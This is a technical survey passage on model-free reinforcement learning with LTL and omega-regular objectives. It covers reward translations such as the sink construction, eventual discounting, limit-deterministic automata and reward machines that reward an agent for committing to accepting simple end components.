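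With probability 1, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component. There are finitely many state-action pairs, so some of them recur. If a recurring action has any chance of leading to a state, over infinitely many tries it leads there infinitely often, so that state recurs too. The recurring actions therefore never lead out of the recurring states. Each recurring state is also reachable from all the others, because the run keeps returning to each of them.

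An end component is accepting if, for at least one Rabin pair, it contains an element of A and none of R. For a Büchi condition, one accepting transition is enough. With probability 1, a run satisfies the objective exactly when the end component it repeats forever is accepting. Once inside an accepting end component, an agent can satisfy the objective with probability 1 by choosing at random among the allowed actions, because it then takes each of them infinitely often. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the objective therefore equals the highest achievable probability of entering an accepting end component and staying there. Because the agent must keep moving around inside the component, some reward machines give reward only for following one fixed plan.

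A planner with a model of the environment can compute these components and then try to reach them, but a learner cannot, because it is not given which transitions are possible. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) describes finding the maximal end components (those not contained in any larger one) as a basic difficulty that average-reward learning does not have.

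### Rewards built on Rabin pairs

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewards based directly on the Rabin condition. For each pair, the agent receives a positive reward on transitions in A and a penalty on transitions in R. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues found two faults in this scheme.

One fault is that the learner has to pick a Rabin pair in advance. In one example, an agent starts in the corner of a grid of four cells. It can rest where it is or choose "go", which moves it sideways with probability p and up or down otherwise. It must never enter the opposite corner, and it must eventually stay for good in one of the two cells next to the start. The agent can always succeed by choosing "go" once and then resting where it lands. But the automaton has a separate Rabin pair for each of the two cells, and the other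 cell counts as a failure under the reward for one pair. An agent that lands in the other cell has to choose "go" again, which may take it into the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, the policy that maximises the reward for either pair succeeds only two times in three.

The other fault remains even when there is only one pair and its R is empty. As in the earlier example of recurring detours, the reward depends on how often the agent takes accepting transitions, while the objective requires only that it keep taking them forever.

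### Replacing recurrence with arrival

Hahn and colleagues avoid both faults by turning "infinitely often" into "eventually". Their construction has four steps:

1. Translate the objective into a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and form its product with the environment.
2. Add a new state t, called the sink, which the agent can never leave.
3. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Redirect every accepting transition to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of its original destinations by ζ.
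4. Give a reward of 1 for every step in the sink and 0 elsewhere. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the sink.

The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities for this. Whenever the simulator produces an accepting transition, the program sends the run to the sink with probability 1 − ζ.

A run that settles in an accepting end component and keeps taking accepting transitions has endless chances to reach the sink. The probability that it escapes n times in a row is ζⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 however rarely the chances come. A run that has settled in a rejecting component gets no further chances. The only error comes from accepting transitions that a run takes on its way to failure, because some of these also lead to the sink. If a policy satisfies the objective with probability P and takes f accepting transitions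 on average before it settles, then

P ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ P + (1 − ζ)f.

This error can make the learner prefer the worse of two routes. For example, route X succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads straight to a dead end. Route Y succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise passes through 10 accepting transitions before a dead end. With ζ = 0.9, a failing run on route Y still has about a 65% chance of reaching the sink, so route Y scores 0.93 against route X's 0.9. With ζ = 0.99, route Y scores 0.82, and the learner correctly prefers route X. The ranking changes at ζ ≈ 0.933.

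Hahn and colleagues proved that there is always such a threshold, above which every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ)f, for the largest f of any memoryless policy, is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example, f is 2 and the gap is 0.1, so any ζ above 0.95 is safe. But f and the gap depend on the transition probabilities, so a learner cannot calculate the threshold in advance. If some policy satisfies the objective with certainty, though, every ζ works in theory, because only such a policy reaches the sink with probability 1.

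In practice, even that case needs a high ζ. Hahn and colleagues tested an environment in which one action leads to failure through a chain with many accepting transitions, and the other leads to success through a chain with none. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, a run reaches the end of it without falling into the sink about once in a million tries. At low values of ζ, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes failed to distinguish the two actions, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success rate jumped to 100%.

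They also ran the method on 21 small environments of 3 to 122 states each. A program with full access to each environment confirmed the learned probabilities. In 19 of the 21, some policy satisfies the objective with certainty, so the experiments rarely tested the case where the theoretical threshold matters.

The reduction also doesn't reward the agent for acting sooner. Suppose a state has two actions, one accepting and one idle, and both lead back to it. An agent that idles now can still take the accepting action later, so Q-learning assigns both actions the value 1. An agent that always broke the tie in favour of idling would never succeed. Hahn and colleagues therefore choose at random among the actions with the highest value. Palasamudram and colleagues face a similar problem when they calculate upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal. Inside an end component without a goal,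 the states' bounds are calculated from one another and all stay at 1, so the algorithm merges the component into a single state.

### Why ordinary discounting misleads

Ordinary discounting removes such ties by giving earlier rewards more weight, but it can then favour a worse route, as it did with the 2-step and 20-step routes to the goal. Longer delays make the error larger. Suppose one route reaches the goal with probability 0.9 after 100 steps and another with probability 0.5 after one step. The first route has the higher discounted value only if 0.9γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.5γ, which requires γ above about 0.994. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the learner takes the one-step route, which fails half the time.

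A designer who knew the length of the route could choose γ accordingly. In many environments, though, the delay depends on chance. Suppose that the better route begins at a door that opens with probability q at each step, and that the agent then reaches the goal nine times in ten. The agent always gets through the door eventually, so q has no effect on the probability of success. But it does affect the discounted value, and the better route now wins only if

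γ > (1 − 1.8q)/(1 − q).

The threshold is about 0.992 for q = 0.01 and about 0.9992 for q = 0.001. Any γ the designer picks is too low if q is small enough, and the learner is not given q.

Raising γ can even make matters worse for endless tasks. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) compares a safe action with a risky one. After the safe action, the agent visits an accepting state every second step. The risky action leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Counted from the first visit, the safe action has a value of 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one α/(1 − γ), so the risky action has the higher value whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5, this requires a success rate above 67%, but with γ = 0.99 a rate of 51% is enough. The threshold falls because a higher γ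 gives more weight to later rewards, and the risky action, when it succeeds, yields rewards twice as often.

### Discounting only when progress occurs

Voloshin and colleagues address this with eventual discounting, which Goodall and Belardinelli apply to safety violations. In endless tasks, the agent earns a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state. Each visit multiplies the value of all later rewards by γ, while steps between visits leave it unchanged. A run that visits accepting states forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whether the visits are 2 steps apart or 2,000. With γ = 0.99, the safe action above is worth 100 and the risky action 100α, so the safe action correctly ranks higher for every α below 1.

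Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, had already arrived at this scheme from the sink construction. With ζ = 0.99, a run takes 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink and earns anything, which makes learning slow. They therefore paid a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and ended the run at the sink. The chance that a run is still going after i accepting transitions is ζⁱ, so the next reward is worth ζⁱ in expectation, exactly as if the learner had discounted it i times. They proved that

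probability of reaching the sink = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

Both versions therefore rank policies identically, and eventual discounting has the same error, which comes from rewarding accepting transitions on runs that later fail. Voloshin and colleagues bound this error. If failing runs visit accepting states at most m times on average under any policy, then the policy that maximises the eventual discounted reward falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most 2m ln(1/γ). For m = 10, that is about 0.20 with γ = 0.99 and 0.02 with γ = 0.999. In finite environments m is always finite, but the learner does not know its value. With infinitely many policies to choose from, m can be infinite, because some policies may repeat the task any number of times before they fail.

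The experiments by Voloshin and colleagues do not test the effect of the discounting, because every version of their learner used it. The versions differed only in whether the learner also received counterfactual experiences, which sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator.

A different reward suits tasks with several goals that must all recur. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses an automaton with several accepting sets, such as one for the ward and one for the pharmacy. The learner keeps a list of the sets it still has to visit, called the accepting frontier. Entering a set on the list earns a reward and removes that set from the list. Once the learner has visited every set, the list resets to all of them except the one just visited. A robot that stays in the ward therefore earns nothing more until it visits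 the pharmacy. If no policy can satisfy the whole objective, the method is designed to find one that visits as many of the sets as possible.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also suggest discounting only on steps that earn a reward, although their method does not require it. They state a theorem that the policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective. Their proof assumes that γ is "properly tuned", but they do not say how to find the right value. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes a tool for comparing such reward schemes, warns that one of the tool's schemes can produce sub-optimal policies.

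Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to make the choice of parameters explicit. They build on a scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues (2019) that discounts heavily at accepting states and lightly, but not by zero, everywhere else. Their formulas use three averages:

- C, the number of accepting states that a run visits before it settles in failure
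- D, the number of non-accepting states that a run visits before it settles in success
- N, the number of steps between accepting visits in a successful run

A reward of at most 1/C per accepting visit and a light discount of γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D) are then sufficient. In the test grid, where some accepting states are easy to find but lead to dead ends, C and D are at most about 10 and N is 1, so the reward is at most 0.1 and γ is 0.95.

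For other environments, Shao and Kwiatkowska bound C and D by the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, and N by the number of states. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, γ would have to be about 0.99999. Even a γ chosen this way can be too low, because the first bound does not always hold. Suppose an agent must advance ten times in a row to get through a chain, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the start. It visits the start 1,024 times on average, while the bound for these 11 states is 22. If the start is accepting and the chain ends in failure, a reward based on the bound would be far too high.

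In 100 runs on the test grid, their method converged to the best policy with γ = 0.99 or 0.995, but not with 0.9. It also failed when they raised the maximum reward from 0.1 to 0.5. A version of Hasanbeig and colleagues' reward did not converge on this grid, and Hahn's and Bozkurt's rewards converged more slowly. These results cover finite environments. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still lists guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

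### No discounted reward works for every environment

No reward function can remove the dependence on unknown probabilities if the discount is a constant below 1 and the environment is left unchanged. Alur and colleagues prove this with an agent that chooses between two buttons. The first leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a state where the agent waits, moving to the goal with probability q at each step.

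Suppose that some reward scheme and some γ are correct for all values of p and q. If p = 1 and q = 0, the first button always succeeds and the second never does, so the first must earn more by some margin. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step are together worth less than half of that margin. If q is instead positive but so small that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at that step, the second button's expected reward hardly changes, because the agent reaches the goal too late to matter. The first button still earns more if p is also lowered to a value close enough to 1. The reward then favours the first button, even though only the second succeeds with probability 1.

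The argument holds however much of the past the reward depends on, so it rules out reward machines of any size. It covers reachability, one of the simplest LTL objectives, and a small change extends it to safety. So there is no optimality-preserving translation from LTL to discounted reward.

This result does not apply to eventual discounting for plain reachability, because eventual discounting does not discount the time before the goal. If the run stays at the goal forever and no other state is accepting, failing runs receive no reward and any γ ranks policies correctly. For objectives in which failing runs can receive some reward first, the right γ again depends on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe both the sink construction and the scheme with two discounts as families of translations, each correct only above a threshold that the learner cannot calculate.

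They also proved a limit on translations that modify the environment, as the sink construction does. If a translation from safety to discounted reward takes at most one step in the original environment for each step in the modified one, it cannot guarantee that a policy with nearly the highest reward has nearly the highest probability of satisfying the specification. A small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly, but it can reduce the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0.

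With limit-average reward, which does not penalise lateness, a two-state reward machine is enough for reachability. It gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards, so the average reward equals the probability of ever reaching it. A similar machine works for safety. Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average reward machines could handle all of LTL if they had access to the environment's states and actions as well as its labels. Le and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that they can, using a machine that rewards the agent for committing to a plan.

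## How does an agent commit to a plan, and what happens when it deviates?

An agent with an endless task can put off success forever without failing at any one step. For example, a robot that must eventually stay in its charging bay can always leave once more and come back later. A reward scheme therefore has to make the agent commit at some point, and then withhold reward if the agent breaks the commitment. In a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, the agent commits by guessing which labels will follow. In the reward machine of Le and colleagues, it commits to a fixed choice of actions. In both cases, an agent that breaks its commitment enters a state that it can't leave and where it earns no reward, even if the run still satisfies the specification.

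### A guess that the agent cannot take back

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has an initial part, where every run starts, and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. Inside the accepting part, the current state and label determine the next state, and no transition leads back to the initial part. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses a version whose initial part is also deterministic, so the only free choice is a jump from the initial part to the accepting part. The jump reads no label, and a run can make it at most once.

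For F G bay, the automaton needs only two states and a trap:

| State | After "bay" | After any other label | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no commitment yet | q₀ | q₀ | to q₁ |
| q₁: committed, accepting | q₁ | trap | none |
| Trap | trap | trap | none |

Kazemi and colleagues point out that a run starting from the accepting state has to satisfy G bay, which is much stricter than F G bay. The agent has to jump at some point because q₀ is not accepting, but after the jump, a single step outside the bay makes the run fail.

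Hasanbeig and colleagues turn each possible jump into an extra action in the product MDP. The action changes the automaton's state but not the environment's, so the agent learns when to jump the same way it learns when to take any other action. A jump can also select one of several ways to succeed. In an example from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), the agent can either bring about b and then c, or jump to a state after which a must hold forever.

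If the agent jumps too early, the automaton can reject a run that satisfies the specification. Suppose the bay has a latch that engages with probability 1/2 on each arrival and then holds the robot there permanently. If the latch doesn't engage, the robot rolls out and drives back in. The latch eventually engages with probability 1, so the robot satisfies F G bay with probability 1. But if the robot jumps to q₁ on its first arrival, it gets an accepting run only half the time. In the other half, it rolls out and the automaton enters the trap, even though the robot will later latch and stay. If it jumps on its third arrival, or earlier if the latch has already engaged, it gets an accepting run with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. If it always waits for the latch to engage before jumping, that probability is 1.

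Reaching the trap therefore means only that the agent guessed wrong, not that it violated the objective. No finite run can violate F G bay, because the robot could always return to the bay and stay there. Hasanbeig and colleagues disregard runs that reach the trap.

### When guesses cost nothing

The maximum probability of producing an accepting run of the automaton, over all policies and their guesses, can be lower than the maximum probability of satisfying the specification. It is never higher, because the automaton accepts only label sequences that satisfy the specification. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP.

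The automaton for F G bay has this property because the agent can safely delay its jump. With probability 1, the run settles in an end component, and if the run satisfies F G bay, every step there is in the bay. The agent can therefore stay in q₀ until it reaches that component and then jump, with no risk of leaving the bay later. The delay does no harm because whether a run satisfies F G bay doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run.

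Other automata require the agent to guess what will happen next. Hahn and colleagues give an extreme example, an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but requires the agent to guess each letter in advance. If a fair coin determines the letters, the probability of guessing ten in a row correctly is about 0.001, and the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, even though every sequence satisfies the specification.

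A single forced guess can also lower an agent's chance of success. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) describes a specification that allows the letter a followed by either a forever or b forever. The agent has to guess the continuation while it reads the first letter, before chance decides which one occurs. Every run satisfies the specification, but the best guess succeeds with probability 2/3. The automaton that forces this guess is limit-deterministic, since its only choice comes at the first step, so limit-determinism alone does not make an automaton good for MDPs.

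Every omega-regular objective has a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, and the usual translations from LTL to limit-deterministic automata guarantee this property. Schewe and colleagues proved that checking an arbitrary automaton for it is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general test is very unlikely. Their own procedure takes exponential time. Hahn and colleagues ran a general-purpose translator on 1,000 random LTL formulas. It produced deterministic automata, which need no guesses, for 315 of them. For the other 685, their tests confirmed the property in 115 cases and left 570 undecided, 69 of those because time ran out. An engineer who needs the property should therefore choose a translation that guarantees it.

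The guarantee also assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's guesses. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to plan for the worst case at every step when each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. If an interval includes 0, a worst-case environment can make that transition possible or impossible after the agent has guessed.

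For example, every run satisfies the specification "stay in the bay from some point on, or be outside it infinitely often", but in the worst case the agent fails whichever part of the automaton it jumps to. If it jumps to the part for staying in the bay, the worst-case transitions move it out once and then keep it inside for good. If it jumps to the part for being outside, they keep it inside from then on. Bahmani and colleagues show that good-for-MDPs automata still suffice if every possible transition keeps a probability above 0. Otherwise the product needs a "good-for-games" automaton, in which the agent can make every choice correctly from the past alone, even against an opponent.

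### Guesses that a learner can discover

A perfect agent loses nothing by guessing in an automaton that is good for MDPs, but a learner guesses poorly at first. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo et al., 2025) notes that a strategy can still make wrong decisions in such an automaton. If the learner's early guesses nearly always end in the trap, it rarely receives a reward and has little to learn from.

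One of Hahn and colleagues' test environments has five boxes with 12 chocolates each. Each action takes a chocolate from one box, or does nothing if that box is empty. The task is to make the total number of chocolates stay odd from some point on. An agent can do this by emptying one box, bringing the total to an odd number and then choosing the empty box forever. Until a box is empty, however, every action changes the total from odd to even or back. The first 11 actions produce six odd totals (59, 57, 55, 53, 51 and 49), and a jump at any of them leads to the trap one step later. An agent that tosses a coin at each odd total to decide whether to jump has a 1 in 64 chance of getting past all six.

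Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for this task. The three-state automaton allows the jump at any odd total. The four-state automaton allows it only after two odd totals in a row, which can't happen until a box is empty. With the same training settings, the learner reliably found an optimal policy with the larger automaton but not with the smaller one. In a second environment, which combined five "eventually always" conditions, the learner succeeded with a 275-state automaton that never offered more than two choices at a time, and failed with a 7-state one. A smaller automaton usually means less work for a planner that knows the environment, but for a learner the number of wrong choices available can matter more.

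Learning is also easier if the agent can take back its guesses. For the task "x for ever from some point on, or y infinitely often", a limit-deterministic automaton commits the agent to one of the two alternatives. Hahn and colleagues built another automaton by hand that lets the agent switch between them any number of times, which improved learning in an environment with misleading early hints.

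Weinhuber and colleagues reduce the number of automaton states by letting the agent revoke its guesses. One of their benchmarks requires "a now and b exactly ten steps later" to happen infinitely often. A deterministic automaton has to remember which of the last ten steps had an a. Their construction tracks one a at a time and lets the agent drop it at any step and start again, so a wrong guess wastes a few steps at most. It needs 11 states, while the better of the two general constructions they tested needs 514 even after reduction. The construction covers only finite patterns that must recur. Kazemi and colleagues let the agent reset the automaton after a wrong guess, and this method also works for F G bay.

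### A loop that earns full reward

A jump commits the agent to an outcome but not to any particular actions. The rewards for accepting transitions still depend on a parameter, such as ζ or the discount factor, whose correct value is not available to the learner. Le and colleagues avoid that parameter by using limit-average reward, a deterministic Rabin automaton and a commitment to actions. They begin with a simpler case in which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can then compute the end components of the product MDP but must still choose what to reward.

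Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting end component and 0 elsewhere fails, and the two-state example from the first section shows why. In that example, action b stays in s₀, action a moves between s₀ and s₁, and the task is to visit s₁ infinitely often.

The two states and all three state-action pairs form an accepting end component, since the agent can't leave and can always reach s₁. Every step therefore earns 1. An agent that always takes a averages 1 and completes the task. An agent that always takes b also averages 1 but never visits s₁. This happens because the accepting component contains a smaller one, s₀ with the action b, which is not accepting, and the reward is the same in both.

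A reward only for visits to s₁ would distinguish these two policies, giving them average rewards of 1/2 and 0. But in other environments it can favour a riskier route, as the recurring detours example showed.

### One action in each state

Le and colleagues eliminate the useless loops by removing the choices that create them. An accepting simple end component (ASEC) is an accepting end component with exactly one allowed action in each state. In the example, the only ASEC contains both states and the action a in each. The loop on b also has just one action, but it is not accepting.

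An agent that follows an ASEC's actions satisfies the objective with probability 1. It has no choice of action, so only chance determines where it goes. Since it can reach every state in the component from every other, it visits all of them infinitely often, including an accepting one, and it never enters a state that the Rabin pair forbids.

Every accepting end component contains an ASEC, which a simple pruning procedure can find:

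1. Pick a state s that has more than one allowed action.
2. Find a path from s to an accepting state that doesn't return to s, and keep the action with which the path begins.
3. Delete one of the other actions in s, along with any states that s can no longer reach.
4. Repeat until every state has one action.

Each round keeps the accepting state, because the path to it doesn't use the deleted action. The remaining states can still reach s, because a route that stops when it first reaches s never uses an action in s. In the example, the path from s₀ to s₁ begins with a, so the procedure deletes b, and one round is enough.

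A product MDP may have several overlapping ASECs, and mixing their actions can again trap the agent in a useless loop. Suppose one ASEC leads from x to y, from y to an accepting state A, and from A back to x. Another leads from y to x, from x to an accepting state B, and from B back to y. An agent that follows the first ASEC from x to y and the second from y to x moves between x and y forever and never reaches A or B, even though each of its actions belongs to one of the ASECs.

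To prevent this, the designer makes a numbered list of ASECs that covers every pair (s, q) in any ASEC. The chosen action in each pair comes from the lowest-numbered ASEC that contains the pair. Here x, y and A follow the first plan, and only B follows the second. An agent that starts in B moves to y and follows the first plan from there. In general, an agent that takes the chosen actions can switch only to a lower-numbered ASEC, so after finitely many switches it stays with a single plan.

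The reward machine has the states of the Rabin automaton plus one more, the deviation state ⊥. It follows three rules:

- As long as the agent has not deviated, the machine tracks the automaton's state q.
- If (s, q) is on the list and the agent takes any action other than the chosen one, the machine moves to ⊥ and stays there for good.
- A step earns 1 if it starts from a pair on the list and the machine is not in ⊥. Every other step earns 0.

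Three policies in the two-state example show the effect. Each cell gives the action and the reward:

| | Always a | Always b | b once, then always a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | a, 1 | b, 1 | b, 1 |
| Step 2 | a, 1 | b, 0 | a, 0 |
| Step 3 | a, 1 | b, 0 | a, 0 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of satisfying the task | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still earns a reward of 1 on the step where it deviates, because the reward depends on the machine's state before the step, but a single reward doesn't affect a long-run average.

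Le and colleagues don't know whether a designer can always compute, in polynomial time, a list that covers every such pair, so they give a variant that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. It uses standard graph algorithms to find the largest accepting end components, then prunes each to one ASEC. The agent earns no reward while it travels through a component to the ASEC, but with probability 1 it arrives after finitely many steps, so the delay doesn't affect its average reward.

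### Why the best-paid policy is the most successful one

Theorem 9 in the paper states that every policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, whatever the probabilities of the possible transitions. These probabilities don't affect the construction because the list of ASECs depends only on which transitions can occur. The proof uses Lemma 10, which has two parts. Let reward(π) be the limit-average reward of a policy π and success(π) its probability of satisfying the specification.

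The first half of the lemma is that reward(π) ≤ success(π) for every policy π. A run that never reaches a pair on the list earns nothing. A run that does reach one averages 1 if the agent takes the chosen actions for ever afterwards, and 0 if it ever deviates. A policy's average reward is therefore the probability that its run averages 1. Such a run ends up following one ASEC for ever, and so satisfies the specification with probability 1. The inequality fails under the earlier scheme, where the policy that always takes b has a reward of 1 and a success probability of 0.

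The second half is that every policy π has a counterpart π′ with success(π) ≤ reward(π′). π′ copies π until it first reaches a pair on the list, and takes the chosen actions from then on. Every run of π′ that reaches such a pair has an average reward of 1. A successful run of π reaches such a pair with probability 1, because it settles in an accepting end component and visits every state there, and that component contains an ASEC. So reward(π′) is at least success(π). This half fails in the two-state example if the reward is for visits to s₁, because always taking action a succeeds with probability 1 but no policy has an average reward above 1/2.

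Now let π* be a policy with the highest average reward and π any other policy. The two halves give

success(π) ≤ reward(π′) ≤ reward(π*) ≤ success(π*),

so no policy succeeds more often than π*. The same chain works for policies that are only nearly optimal. If π* falls short of the highest reward by 0.01, it falls short of the highest success probability by at most 0.01. This is useful in practice, since a learner may never reach the exact optimum.

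By the theorem, every policy with the highest reward is among the most successful, but a policy that is among the most successful may still have the lowest possible reward. The policy that takes b once and then always a succeeds with probability 1 and averages 0. A policy that takes a but switches to b on 1% of its visits to s₀ also does, because it is certain to take b eventually. After 500 visits, it has less than a 1% chance of having avoided ⊥. A policy's average reward is therefore a lower bound on its success probability. An average of 0.9 means that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9, but an average of 0 gives no information about whether it succeeds.

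### Reading ⊥ as a safety alarm

The machine enters ⊥, a permanent zero-reward state, when the agent leaves its plan, which is not always when the agent breaks its rule. In the petrol station example, ⊥ would work as a violation warning because the car does both on the same step. In general, such a warning would give false alarms and miss real violations.

False alarms occur because ⊥ depends on a plan that the designer picked from several good ones. Suppose a robot's only rule is never to enter a hazard, and it can stay safely in either of two rooms. If the list begins with "stay in room A", a robot that walks from room A to room B enters ⊥, even though it can still remain safe forever. With a different list, the same walk might be the chosen action. In the two-state example, every alarm is false, because no finite run can violate the task.

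Missed violations occur because the machine can enter ⊥ only from a pair on the list. In the earlier example, a robot has to deliver medicine and must not enter the wet corridor while carrying it. Before the delivery, no pair belongs to an ASEC, because an ASEC for this task must contain a pair in which the delivery is complete, and no action can undo a delivery. If the robot takes the medicine through the wet corridor, the automaton moves to its violation state and the reward stays at 0. The machine never enters ⊥, because the robot did not yet have a plan from which it could deviate.

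Giving zero reward after a deviation is also dangerous, because every action in ⊥ earns 0, including one that leads into a hazard. A policy with the highest average reward enters ⊥ with probability 0, so Theorem 9 does not restrict what it would do there. Suppose a motor fault pushes the robot from room A into room B. The robot has broken no rule and could still stay safe, but it now earns the same reward whether or not it avoids the hazard.

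In this version, ⊥ also replaces the automaton's state, so after a deviation the machine no longer records whether the run has broken a rule. The version for unknown transitions keeps the automaton's state next to the deviation flag. With the simpler machine, an engineer who wants to detect violations has to run the safety automaton separately and watch for its violation state.

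## What can an agent learn from the transitions it has observed?

A designer who wants to reward an agent for committing to a fixed plan has to know which plans exist, and that depends on which transitions are possible. The agent often doesn't know this at the start and discovers that a transition is possible only when it occurs during a run. Le and colleagues therefore give their general reward machine a record of every transition the agent has observed, and the machine's list of plans depends on that record, so the possible transitions don't have to be known in advance. But the machine is enormous, and a finite record can't show whether an unobserved transition is impossible or merely rare.

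### A reward machine that records transitions

Each state of the general machine has three parts, written (q, f, E):

- q is the current state of the Rabin automaton.
- f is a flag, which is ⊥ if the agent has deviated from a plan and ⊤ otherwise.
- E is the set of product transitions in the run so far, each of the form ((s, q), a, (s′, q′)).

The machine starts in (q₀, ⊤, ∅). Every set E has its own numbered list of ASECs, calculated as if the transitions in E were the only possible ones. As in the simpler machine, the lowest-numbered ASEC that contains a pair determines the action at that pair.

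Suppose the agent takes action a in the pair (s, q) and arrives in (s′, q′). The step earns 1 if the flag is ⊤ and (s, q) is on the list for E, and 0 otherwise. The machine then replaces q with q′ and updates the flag and the record:

| Transition already in E? | Flag before | Pair and action | Flag after | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | ⊤ or ⊥ | Any | ⊤ | E plus the new transition |
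| Yes | ⊥ | Any | ⊥ | E |
| Yes | ⊤ | Pair on the list, action not the chosen one | ⊥ | E |
| Yes | ⊤ | Any other case | ⊤ | E |

Le and colleagues illustrate the machine with the petrol station, where the car must make exactly one visit. In the run below, the car makes its visit, stays on the road for two steps and then wrongly goes back:

| Step | From | Action | To | New transition? | Reward |
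|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s₀, q₀) | b | (s₁, q₁) | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | (s₁, q₁) | b | (s₀, q₁) | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | (s₀, q₁) | a | (s₀, q₁) | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | (s₀, q₁) | a | (s₀, q₁) | No | 1 |
| 5 | (s₀, q₁) | b | (s₁, q₂) | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | (s₁, q₂) | b | (s₀, q₂) | Yes | 0 |

After step 3, E contains enough evidence for a plan, because it includes a transition from (s₀, q₁) back to itself and q₁ is accepting. From step 4, the car earns 1 for every step on the road. As with the simpler machine, it still earns 1 on the step where it leaves the plan, which is step 5 here. After that it earns nothing, because no plan exists once the automaton is in q₂.

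The flag stays at ⊤ throughout this run, even though step 5 breaks the rule. The transition at step 5 is new, and the car can never repeat it because it cannot return to q₁. Unlike ⊥ in the simpler machine, the flag therefore does not indicate the violation, which is visible only in the change of q to q₂.

The flag does change in the earlier two-state environment, where the agent must keep visiting s₁ and action b leaves it in s₀. After the agent takes a twice, E contains the whole plan. Taking b for the first time adds a transition to E and leaves the flag at ⊤. Taking it again repeats a known deviation, so the flag becomes ⊥. All three possible transitions are now in E, so the flag can never return to ⊤ and the agent earns 0 from then on.

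### Why a new transition restores the flag

A plan that looks sound on partial evidence may be unsound, and an agent that abandons such a plan should not permanently lose its reward for doing so. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor between two rooms, each with a charger. It has to reach a charger and eventually stay at one permanently. In room B, the action "stay" always works. In room A, it works 99 times in 100, and otherwise the robot rolls back into the corridor. A robot that relies on room A will keep rolling out, so it can succeed only by settling in room B.

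Suppose the robot enters room A and stays for one step. The only transition in E for "stay" in room A now leads back to room A. Based on E alone, staying in room A is an ASEC, and each further step there earns a reward of 1. If the robot keeps staying, it rolls out after 100 steps on average. Once E includes that new transition, staying in room A no longer counts as an ASEC.

The robot may also leave by choice before this happens. Its first departure is a new transition, so the flag remains ⊤. If the robot returns to room A and leaves again, it repeats a known transition against the current plan, and the flag becomes ⊥. When it then enters room B for the first time, that new transition restores the flag to ⊤. After one step at the charger, staying in room B is also on the list, and every later step earns 1. If ⊥ were permanent, the robot would earn nothing in room B, even though it would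 be completing the task.

Any new transition restores the flag, even one that does not change the available plans. An agent cannot use this to indefinitely escape the consequences of deviating, because a finite environment has only finitely many transitions to discover.

### The guarantee without prior knowledge

Lemma 14 extends the two inequalities that Le and colleagues proved for known transitions. The first is that a policy's limit-average reward is never higher than its probability of success. E can grow only finitely many times, so it eventually stops changing. A run's average reward is 1 only if the run eventually follows a plan on the final list for ever. In that case, the agent takes each of the plan's actions infinitely often, and with probability 1 it sees every outcome those actions can have, including any hidden exit like the one in room A. The plan is therefore an ASEC of the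 real environment, and the run satisfies the objective. Transitions elsewhere in the environment may still be missing from E, but they don't affect this run.

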